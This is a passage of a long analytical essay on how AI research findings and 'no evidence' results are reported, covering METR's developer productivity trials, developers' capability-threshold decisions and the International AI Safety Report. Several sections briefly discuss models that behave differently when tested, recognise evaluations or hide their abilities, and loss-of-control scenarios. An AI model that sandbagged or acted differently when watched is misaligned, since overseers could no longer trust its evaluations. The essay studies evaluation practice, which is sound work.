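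TU Darmstadt had announced that AI models were "apparently less capable of learning independently than previously assumed". The Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel's headline said almost the same, and the Frankfurter Rundschau's translates as "ChatGPT and co. are dumber than expected – but still a threat", according to TU Darmstadt's *ChatGPT & co. are dumber than expected* (2024). Two newspapers are a small sample, but they reported the same study as GZERO and New Atlas, and the most obvious difference is which announcement their headlines resemble.

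Bath could have written the following, though journalists would probably have found it less exciting: "Models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA solved few of our 22 test tasks without examples or special training. We found no sign that they reason in complex ways on their own, but we don't know whether later models will."

### What the authors were answering

In 2023, many people argued that because abilities had appeared unpredictably in larger models, dangerous ones might be next, and some cited this when they called for a pause in AI development. That argument would lose much of its force if the earlier abilities had a single, fairly dull explanation. Lu and colleagues did weaken the argument, but they were not trying to assess every route to catastrophe.

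When the LessWrong commenter objected to the abstract, one of the authors replied that the paper was about "latent hazardous abilities", and that nothing suggested models could plan and reason independently of what their prompts required. The commenter had found the same result worrying, because if prompts bring out most of a model's abilities, existing models may have many more that nobody has yet found the right prompt for. The two positions are compatible, since the author was reassuring people about models acting on their own and the commenter was concerned about what people could get models to do.

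The age of the models is a harder objection to answer. GPT-3 was four years old when Bath made its announcement. Berti and colleagues call the study valuable for its time but question its relevance to newer models, such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a test of PhD-level science questions. That score makes "highly unlikely" look rash, but it doesn't refute the theory on its own, because a model could get it by drawing on similar questions in its training data.

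Bath's forecast has since proved wrong. METR found that the AI systems of 2026 sped up Anthropic's research, and it is difficult to see how they could have done so without complex reasoning.

The theory may have survived in a narrower form. In an October 2026 version of their paper, Bonial and colleagues limit their claims to text-only language models, excluding agents and models that use tools. Like AI Impacts, they also name a result that would count against them: a model that still applies its knowledge to new problems after researchers have altered the prompts so that it can't rely on familiar patterns from its training data.

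They write that the evidence so far has not met this condition, but much of that evidence is old. In one study they cite, from 2023, models had to spot a social blunder, such as a guest saying he dislikes apple pie to a host who has just baked one. The best models, from the Flan-T5 family, scored 0.4, while children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82. Flan-T5 is several generations older than ChatGPT's successors. Another cited study, from 2024, found that models did worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10, though still better than chance. Both tests would be easy to repeat on the models of 2026, but until someone does, the failures are evidence only about Flan-T5 and its contemporaries.

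## METR's developer trial and its list of what it did not show

The University of Bath announced a conclusion about all AI without listing the models its researchers had tested. Eleven months later, in July 2025, METR was much more careful with its study of whether AI tools make software developers faster. It put "Early-2025 AI" in the title and listed six conclusions that the study did not support. The study found a slowdown rather than no effect, but readers could easily take it and confidently conclude that AI does not make developers more productive.

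### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For most tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

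On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Over 246 tasks, access to AI increased it by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast a cut of nearly 40%.

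The slowdown barely reached statistical significance. An interval about an eighth wider would have included zero, and Becker and colleagues report that one alternative method gives a somewhat wider interval. The gap between what developers believed and what METR measured is much better supported, since even a 2% slowdown, the low end of the interval, is far from the 20% time saving developers believed they had achieved.

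METR wanted to know how much AI speeds up AI research. It told recruits that it particularly wanted to learn when models might create a feedback loop in AI progress, a possibility AI Impacts had considered in 2018. Gary Marcus, who had criticised OpenAI's statistics, quotes an email from METR in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* (2025), which says that part of its motive was to see how close AI was to "automating the role of an AI lab research engineer". People often propose measuring the speed-up by asking staff at AI companies how much faster they work, but the trial showed that such answers can be badly misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls the result a snapshot but describes the method as promising for early warning.

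### The six non-claims

Becker and colleagues headed their list "We do *not* provide evidence that" and gave a reason beside each entry:

| No evidence that... | Reason |
|---|---|
| AI fails to speed up many or most developers | METR does not claim that its participants or their projects represent most software work |
| AI fails to speed up people in other fields | METR studied only software |
| AI will fail to speed up developers in this setting in the near future | Progress is hard to predict and has been substantial |
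| Nobody could get a speedup here by using existing AI better | Better prompts, more computation or training on a particular project might help |
| People with much more experience of AI would see no speedup | More experience could plausibly help |
| AI sped up none of these developers' tasks | METR estimates that some developers were faster with AI |

The paper also has an ordinary caveats section, in which Becker and colleagues "caution readers against overgeneralizing". Such sections mostly describe the study, so readers have to work out for themselves which conclusions go too far. METR's list names the mistaken conclusions, so an editor can check a draft headline against it.

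The list has weaknesses. It is in an appendix, its statement that "We do not provide evidence that AI systems do not currently speed up" most developers takes a moment to understand, and it leaves out what METR expected. METR's email to Marcus was more helpful because it included that METR expected greater benefits on smaller projects and for less experienced developers. WHO's clarification about immunity was also better than its first statement because it included what WHO expected.

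The evidence for the last entry is also thin. METR estimated that 12 of the 16 developers were slower with AI and four were faster. But each developer did only about 15 tasks, so the individual estimates are very noisy. By a rough calculation, if AI had slowed everyone by exactly 19%, chance alone would still have made four or five of them look faster. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reports that one participant, Quentin Anthony, cut his time by 38%. There is about a one-in-four chance that someone in a group of 16 would do that well by luck. METR also found that developers were not slowed down on the tasks for which they had forecast the largest time savings, which is better support for the entry.

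METR (2025) also explained how it chose the title of the chart that people were most likely to share. It considered "Developers Overestimate Speedup", because the evidence for that was stronger and more likely to apply elsewhere. It kept the slowdown in the title because it had measured one. It also worried that if it was overestimating AI itself, playing down the result would mislead people. It put as much context as it could into the title and subtitle, since many people would see nothing else. METR had learned this from its earlier paper on the length of tasks that AI can complete, after many people took a finding about automatically scorable software tasks to cover all tasks.

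### What survived in the news

Reuters' *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds* (2025) limited the finding to "some" developers and to "experienced" ones. Three other headlines left out both limits. Kobie's *Think AI coding tools are speeding up work?* continues that they are "actually slowing developers down". IT Brew's *AI coding tools might actually be slowing you down* (2025) applied the finding to any reader, and eWeek's *Surprise* applied it to "Developers Using AI".

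The articles covered METR's caveats better than the headlines did. IT Brew and eWeek both quoted METR's warning that future models might speed up developers in the same setting. In TIME, *AI Promised Faster Coding. This Study Disagrees* (Perrigo, 2025) added that less experienced coders might benefit more and that developers were still learning to use these tools. Fortune ran a story in July 2025 and republished a version of it the following January as *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026). The table compares four pieces with METR's list, whose two entries about better use of existing tools are merged.

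| Disclaimer | Reuters | Perrigo | Rogelberg | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other developers may be faster with AI | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Future models may do better | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better or more practised use may help | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| The result does not cover other fields | No | No | No | No |
| Some participants or tasks were faster | No | No | No | No |

The two disclaimers that press coverage preserved best also appear in the paper's introduction, in sentences that journalists could copy. This may have helped more than the list did, since DailyAI kept RAND's caveat about future models in 2024 even though RAND had published no such list.

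The missing disclaimer about other fields mattered when writers used the trial to discuss the whole economy. The Atlantic's *Just How Bad Would an AI Bubble Be?* (2025) called the trial the strictest test so far of AI in real work, and used it to argue that the productivity gains propping up the US economy seemed very far off. The article also warned that no single experiment is conclusive. According to the blog Inside View (2025), it acknowledged later in the piece that the tools had since improved and that the participants were experts.

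### Fair and careless generalisation

Readers are entitled to generalise from a study, and "no evidence" is too strict a description of most entries on METR's list. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI slowed most professional developers in early 2025. If METR's result was 60% likely if AI did slow most of them and 30% likely if it didn't, she should raise her estimate to 33%. METR also generalised when it called the slowdown "some evidence" that AI is less capable in practice than benchmarks suggest.

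Reuters wrote that the findings challenge the belief that AI *always* makes expensive engineers much more productive. That is fair, because one good counterexample refutes "always". Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, had an obvious temptation to exaggerate, but he wrote that the result would be a serious blow "IF this is a general, replicable finding" and quoted METR's caveats at length.

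METR's trial was a poor guide even to coding in general, because it studied experts working on code they knew thoroughly, and METR found signs that this familiarity contributed to the slowdown. The Atlantic argued that if AI fails to help with coding, supposedly its strongest area, people should expect less of it elsewhere. That inference is reasonable, but the trial did not show that AI fails to help with coding in general.

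A commenter on *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant's LessWrong post, complained that people were trying to read the result as narrowly as possible. The commenter thought it "generalizes pretty well", and that AI was more likely to slow developers down, except for the least competent ones doing routine work. Others can test this claim because it was stated openly, and the evidence from a randomised trial goes against it. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had 96 Google engineers do a complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval.

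Other readings were careless. Rogelberg wrote that the AI tools were "brand new" to the participants, which would give readers an easy explanation for the slowdown. But 93% had used language models before, although only 44% had used Cursor. She also described the study's purpose as, broadly, to "pump the brakes" on the adoption of AI, whereas METR was worried about how fast AI research might accelerate and wanted to measure that.

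### The follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR again decided at random which ones they could do with AI. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

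Neither result is statistically significant, so the headline "METR finds no significant speedup" would have been true but badly misleading, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

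Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on seven tasks out of ten and 60% on the other three, and that all ten would take equally long without it. The overall saving is 25%. If developers submit only the first seven, the trial will find 10%, and adding participants will only narrow the confidence interval around that wrong number.

Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI.

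METR called its data "an unreliable signal". It wrote that the AI tools of late 2025 had probably made open-source developers faster, but that the missing people and tasks hid the true size of the gain. This is a good way to report a result one doesn't trust, because METR gave its best guess, its reason for doubt, and the likely direction of the bias, which probably made AI look less useful than it was. METR also called the data very weak evidence for the *size* of the improvement since early 2025, but the data could still be stronger evidence that there was an improvement. A rough calculation that treats the two groups as independent gives only about a 2% probability that chance would produce a change as large as the one from 19% more time to 18% less.

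METR went too far in describing its estimate as likely "a lower-bound" on the true effect. The missing tasks suggest that the true saving was larger, but chance could have pushed the estimate in either direction, and both intervals still include a slowdown. OpenAI had made the opposite mistake when it treated its best estimate of uplift as a maximum.

METR's other methods have their own biases. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) used an AI model to estimate how long the tasks of seven METR staff would have taken without AI. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR called a "soft upper bound". Respondents to a METR survey in May 2026 thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later (METR, 2026). METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because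 they remembered the 2025 trial.

The follow-up was also misreported, despite its careful wording. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. Those posts gave the estimate for ten developers but left out METR's warning that it was unreliable.

### Findings that expire

When Fortune republished its story in January 2026, it still called the trial "recent" and noted that future tools might help developers. That caveat was out of date, because the trial's developers had done most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and many open-source developers had since started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. A reader in January would naturally have thought that the better tools were yet to come.

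A correction may not reach everyone who saw the original finding. The blogger at Birchtree remembered the original result as being "all over the place", but came across the February update only some time after METR published it (*an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026). People will keep repeating the first finding, so its date has to be in the sentence they repeat. Words like "current" and "cutting-edge" make the problem worse because they seem to refer to a later date each time somebody quotes them. METR itself used "current AI tools" in its email to Marcus.

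A date alone can be ambiguous. Someone who dated the result by its publication in July 2025 would attribute it to models such as Claude 4 Opus, which came out after most of the work was done. Naming the model prevents that mistake, and giving the date helps readers who don't remember when each model came out. This summary would have aged well: "In early 2025, 16 experienced developers took about 19% longer on familiar projects when they could use AI tools, mainly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet."

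METR's assessment of Anthropic showed that, by October 2026, AI could speed up AI research. Anyone who had shortened the trial's result to "AI doesn't speed up developers" and concluded that AI couldn't speed up AI research would have been wrong by then.

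## AI developers' safety reports: "no evidence" and "cannot rule out"

Companies that build AI models have to act on their own findings, including inconclusive ones, whereas METR could publish its trial of software developers and leave readers to decide what to do about it. These companies test new models for dangerous abilities, and several have set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards. When the tests can't show whether a model has reached a threshold, whether the company adds safeguards depends on its default.

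In 2025, a model reached Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use them. Nobody can safely test that directly, so evaluators give the model proxy tasks, ask outside experts to probe it, and compare the results with those of earlier models. Staff then judge whether the model has reached the threshold.

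### What a failed test shows

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that the model fails with the instructions, tools and number of attempts used in the test.

Their example is a test of whether models can exploit buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. If a company had set its threshold at 50%, the new scaffolding would have moved the model from far below it to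 far above it.

Extra attempts can make a large difference even without better tools. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. That is good enough for a hacker, who can usually see at once whether an attack has worked. It is less useful to someone growing a virus, who may need weeks to find out that the instructions were wrong.

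Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests cannot prove an upper bound on what a model can do, which they call a fundamental limit. But a company deciding on safeguards only needs the probability of a dangerous capability to be low enough, and a test that finds nothing can provide that if it would very likely have detected the capability. Barnett and Thiergart describe when a test might be that sensitive. For misuse by people, evaluators don't have to find everything the model can do. They only have to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous help out of it, and testing a version without safety training gives them an advantage. They lose that advantage if someone steals the model, and they may never have it over a government's weapons scientists.

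For a model acting on its own, the standard is much higher, because the model might use abilities that no evaluator had brought out. Models may also behave differently when tested, which lowers detection power. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of its analysis.

### Inability arguments

A developer who wants to rely on failed tests can use an *inability argument*, which claims that a model is too weak to cause serious harm even with all restrictions removed. It is one way to build a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The standard version in *Safety Cases* (2024) has six steps:

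1. A red team has identified ways to cause serious harm with an unrestricted model.
2. It has designed proxy tasks that a model would have to manage in order to carry out any of them.
3. The model fails these tasks even after extra training on them.
4. The extra training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will go on failing as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good as real users, and the model itself, at thinking of harmful strategies.

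Only the third step is a test result. The others are judgements about how good the test was. If each of the six steps is 90% probable and they are independent, the probability that all six hold is only 53%. If one fails, the model may still be harmless, but the developer has not shown that it is. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument for a system of its time, but warns that such an argument might not be sufficient even for near-term systems.

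An inability argument also fails when the model starts passing the proxy tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound. The model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, and METR reported that it could not set an upper bound with them. Using other evidence as well, including some from Anthropic, METR still thought the model was roughly on trend. It also judged the model "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

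A system card is a developer's own safety report on a release. In the summary of the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model remained "well below the capability level of our human engineers" and on the expected trend, and that METR's testing was "consistent with this conclusion". This is accurate, but a test without hard enough tasks could give similar results for a somewhat more capable model. The summary would have been more informative if it had mentioned that METR's tests found no upper limit.

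### Who has to prove what

Anthropic's policy in 2025 put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. The company had to strengthen its safeguards unless it had determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" a threshold. It first did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included software that blocks dangerous conversations about weapons, and more than 100 measures against theft of the model.

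Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections but "could not rule out the need" for them. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic was still studying the question and said it might return to the weaker safeguards if they were enough. Here "could not rule out" meant that the tests had not settled the question, whereas in the 2007 intelligence estimate on Iran it meant that something was improbable but serious.

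The announcement, as the Longterm Wiki quotes it, was clearer. Anthropic wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks" was not possible this time, although it had been for every earlier model. It added that it had ruled out the need for the next level up, ASL-4, and the need for ASL-3 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These comparisons make the statement informative because they show that Anthropic did not say the same about every model and every risk.

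Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the product as having "High" capability in biology, which it defined as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could do this. OpenAI's wording implies that danger normally has to be proved and that the company chose to act without proof, whereas Anthropic had reported that it could not show safety.

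Readers also can't tell from the word "definitive" how much evidence OpenAI had. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, quotes Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who wrote that "the risk is very real" but that the company couldn't say for sure. A reader might put the probability at 5% after reading only OpenAI's official sentence, or at 50% after reading only Barak's post. OpenAI then used almost the same sentence for GPT-5, so readers could not tell whether the evidence had become stronger.

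By 2026 Anthropic had a lower threshold, CB-1, for existing chemical and biological weapons and a higher one, CB-2, for novel ones. In June, it treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that the model "does not cross the threshold" for CB-2. It added that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In its September system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching CB-1 too. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

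When a developer writes "we treat the model as" having an ability, nobody has to prove that the ability exists, so the burden remains on showing safety. Writing that the model "does not cross" a threshold is a verdict that it lacks the ability, and anyone who disagrees seems to need proof. Under the policy Anthropic described in 2025, a much less clear judgement might itself have been a reason to add safeguards. According to gentic.news, Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds. A reader who saw only the verdict would not know that Anthropic had acted more cautiously than the verdict implied.

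The same article argues that gaps in measurement bias companies towards "not crossed". This is true if a company waits for proof of danger before adding safeguards, but the gaps have the opposite effect if it adds safeguards unless it has proof of safety. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that adds safeguards unless the chance is below 5% will add them, while one that waits until the chance is above 95% will not.

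Google DeepMind's wording is the shortest. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its "Critical Capability Levels" for automating and accelerating machine-learning research as "CCL not reached". The label would be the same whether the model was far below the level, was just below it, or had been given tests that could not show whether it had reached the level. This wording leaves the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the model has reached the level.

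| Model and threshold | Decision | What the wording requires someone to show |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 | "Could not rule out the need" | That the model is far enough below |
| ChatGPT agent, High in biology | Treated as High without "definitive evidence" | That the model is above, though OpenAI acted anyway |
| Claude Opus 5.5, known weapons | Treated as reaching it | That the model is below |
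| Claude Mythos 5 and 5.2, novel weapons | Judged not to have crossed it | That the model is above |
| Gemini 4 Argon, AI research | "CCL not reached" | That the model is above |

The thresholds can also change between decisions. Anthropic's August risk report has a section on an updated threshold for novel weapons, so "not crossed" may not refer to the same threshold in June and November. A developer can avoid this confusion by stating the threshold in the sentence that reports the decision.

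### "Not ruled out" becomes "can"

Several news outlets reported OpenAI's precaution as a finding. Nolan's headline in Fortune said that ChatGPT agent "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development". Her article included OpenAI's caveat, but several paragraphs down. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that OpenAI was treating the model as High because it could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Those words come from the sentence in which OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

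IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk, Strengthens Safety Measures* kept a caveat but changed its meaning. OpenAI was unsure whether the model could help a novice at all. The article reported no direct evidence that the model *had enabled* severe harm, but also reported that testing "revealed it could assist non-experts". It therefore presented the ability as established and only actual harm as unproven.

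OpenAI made these mistakes easy to make. "High capability" sounds like a measurement, and the company put its doubt in a subordinate clause. Barak's posts also gave reporters reason to think the danger was real. A label such as "High safeguards, capability unconfirmed" would have been harder to misquote.

Others reported the decisions correctly. TechRepublic wrote in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that Claude Opus 4 had not technically passed the threshold but that Anthropic could not rule out that it had. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for choosing the High classification "even without definitive evidence of risk".

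### Sixteen answers and a missing one

The opposite mistake can begin inside the company, when "not shown to have crossed" is treated as "shown to be safe". In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so they could no longer distinguish it from a more capable one. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

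METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes the survey's answer options. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all sixteen employees would have chosen it even if they had thought the chance was 40%. Anthropic nevertheless used the answers to support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

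The survey's wording also encouraged that answer. According to its title and opening, the survey would help decide whether to rule the threshold in or out, and its key table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five employees initially gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant. It did not do the same for employees whose answers implied less risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the exchanges.

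Anthropic then reported that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR expected Anthropic to correct its statement. It also recommended allowing any percentage as an answer, or adding an option for a chance below 1%.

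On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. The lack of such reports is also an absence of evidence, but a better one, because so many people were using the model that somebody would probably have noticed full automation and announced it. They would have been less likely to notice AI speeding up research inside a company, and METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked this possibility. In November, METR reported such a speedup at Anthropic.

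In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. It also contained the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". "Not yet" was therefore Anthropic's best guess, but the public could not see how close the estimate was to two. METR had read both versions and thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold.

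The threshold's wording made "not yet" even less reassuring. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that it applies when Anthropic observes *or expects* progress at twice the earlier rate, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a stock-market filing that month, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

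### Outside checks

Outsiders can examine a developer's finding of "not crossed", but often under conditions the developer sets. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They state at the start that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, that their review was "relatively lightweight", and that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

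A right of veto weakens the evidence from favourable reviews, because readers may never see the unfavourable ones. Anthropic had the same right over METR's review of the February report, but it allowed METR to tell people that the review was under way, so it would have been suspicious if the review had never appeared. The review did appear, and it included criticism of the survey, which is good evidence that Anthropic was not using the veto to suppress criticism.

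Readers still depend on the company to mention what matters. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the amount Anthropic had disclosed moderately reassuring, provided "they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

In another outside review, MCNAIR examined Anthropic's public evidence for a "not crossed" judgement, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialised expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. The judgement depended mostly on people probing the model and finding its advice inadequate. MCNAIR found that these evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

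Even a unanimous verdict from so few people leaves a lot of doubt. If nine independent experts all found the model inadequate, the share of similar experts who would disagree could still be as high as 28%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With three experts, it could be 63%. The experts may have had good reasons for their verdict that are not reflected in this calculation, but outsiders could rely on those reasons only if Anthropic published them.

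Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance. Barnett and Thiergart explain why the tests might miss one. Developers hope to see precursors, easier abilities that appear before the dangerous ones and give them time to prepare. But the dangerous abilities could follow before the next test, or appear at the same time as the precursors. A thorough test of the finished model might still catch a sudden new ability before the public could misuse it. If the danger is the model acting on its own, that test might come too late, because the company may already be using the model internally.

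Better reporting would at least let outsiders judge how much weight to give a negative result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, with 28 criteria in six categories and examples of good reporting. They wrote it because developers' reports often contain too little information for anyone else to assess the quality of the tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used the criteria to compare three developers' reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed.

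The first version of STREAM focuses on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, so it is less useful for a decision like the one on Mythos 5.1, which depended mostly on a few experts' impressions. A reporting standard also does not make a test more likely to find a dangerous ability. A developer could meet every criterion with a weak test, though readers would then have a much better chance of noticing the weakness.

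## The International AI Safety Report and the policy dispute over missing evidence

An AI developer's safety report covers only that company's models. Governments also wanted an overview of the research, so they set up the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. People often compare it with the IPCC's climate assessments. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), was the work of 96 experts. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026. Neither edition recommends specific policies.

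### Ordinary words instead of a scale

The IPCC defines its terms for likelihood and confidence, but the International AI Safety Report presented its main findings in both editions without doing so, and used words like "likely" and "plausible" in their everyday senses. The 2026 edition called it "plausible" that AI progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. These outcomes exclude one another, so "plausible" can mean little more than "possible" here, and readers can't tell which outcome the experts consider most probable.

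The 2026 edition contains forecasts of AI capabilities, made with the Forecasting Research Institute. But it gives no probability for loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is defensible, because IPCC authors with limited evidence and low agreement would not state a likelihood either, though they would have to rate the evidence and the agreement. Bengio and colleagues wrote only that "some" experts consider loss of control implausible while "others" take it seriously, which would fit a split of 95 to 5 in either direction.

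They handle gaps in the evidence better. Each risk section has a part headed "Evidence gaps", and the one on biological and chemical weapons states that it is unclear whether existing tests "under- or overestimate risk". Like the IPCC's sentence about floods, this statement mentions both directions, so readers are unlikely to take it as reassurance.

A note that Bengio added to the 2025 edition is also well worded, since readers can see from it that evidence was missing because it was too early to have any. OpenAI had announced test results for its o3 model after the experts finished writing. Bengio wrote that there was "no information to confirm nor rule out" major new or immediate risks, and explained that no public information was available yet about the model's real-world capabilities.

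The summary of the 2026 edition describes the evidence on jobs less carefully. It states that early evidence "shows no effect" on overall employment, but the section on labour markets reports only that studies in the United States and Denmark "found no relationship" between AI and overall employment. Many psychologists also make the mistake of reporting a null result as no effect.

### What changed between the editions

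The two summaries word the same risks differently:

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Whether current AI could cause loss of control | "Broad consensus" that it lacks the capabilities | "Current systems lack the capabilities", but are improving |
| Whether future AI will | Some experts say implausible, some likely, some a modest chance that warrants attention | Some experts say implausible, others likely enough to "merit attention" |
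| Obstacles to making biological weapons | Attempts still need "substantial additional resources and expertise" | "Difficult to assess" how far material barriers still hold people back |

On current systems, the 2025 wording describes what experts agree about, while the 2026 wording describes the AI systems themselves. Finding nothing was weaker evidence in 2026 than a year earlier, although the change in wording might lead a reader to think that the evidence had become stronger. Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which lowers the tests' detection power and could let dangerous capabilities go undetected.

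The experts relied partly on tests that a model might recognise, but they also noted that AI agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. These failures are better evidence, because a model hiding its abilities would also have to do badly at work that paying customers wanted done.

The sentence on future systems is less informative in the 2026 report. The 2025 version distinguished experts who thought loss of control likely within several years from those who gave it a modest probability but worried about its severity. The 2026 version gives no time period, and its "others" could include both groups, since someone who puts the probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% could both agree that it merits attention. Readers might also conclude that nobody thinks loss of control likely any more, though the 2026 report may only have shortened the sentence.

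The change on biological weapons is easier to explain. The 2025 report described a barrier that still held. A year later, the new report said the barrier was hard to assess and attributed the view that it remained significant to "some experts". Models had improved in the meantime, and in one study o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. Readers can infer from the new wording that an earlier reason for reassurance has weakened, but not that the barrier has gone.

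### The evidence dilemma

Both editions describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures that governments adopt early, on little evidence, may be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave governments unprepared for harm or unable to prevent it. The dilemma is worst if AI capabilities improve in sudden leaps, because there may be little time between the first clear evidence and the harm.

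The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, uses the same term in its preliminary report. It warns that governments need evidence to make decisions, but that by the time the evidence exists "it might be too late to make them". This description leaves out the possibility that early action could prove unnecessary, so on its own it makes a stronger case for acting early than the International AI Safety Report does.

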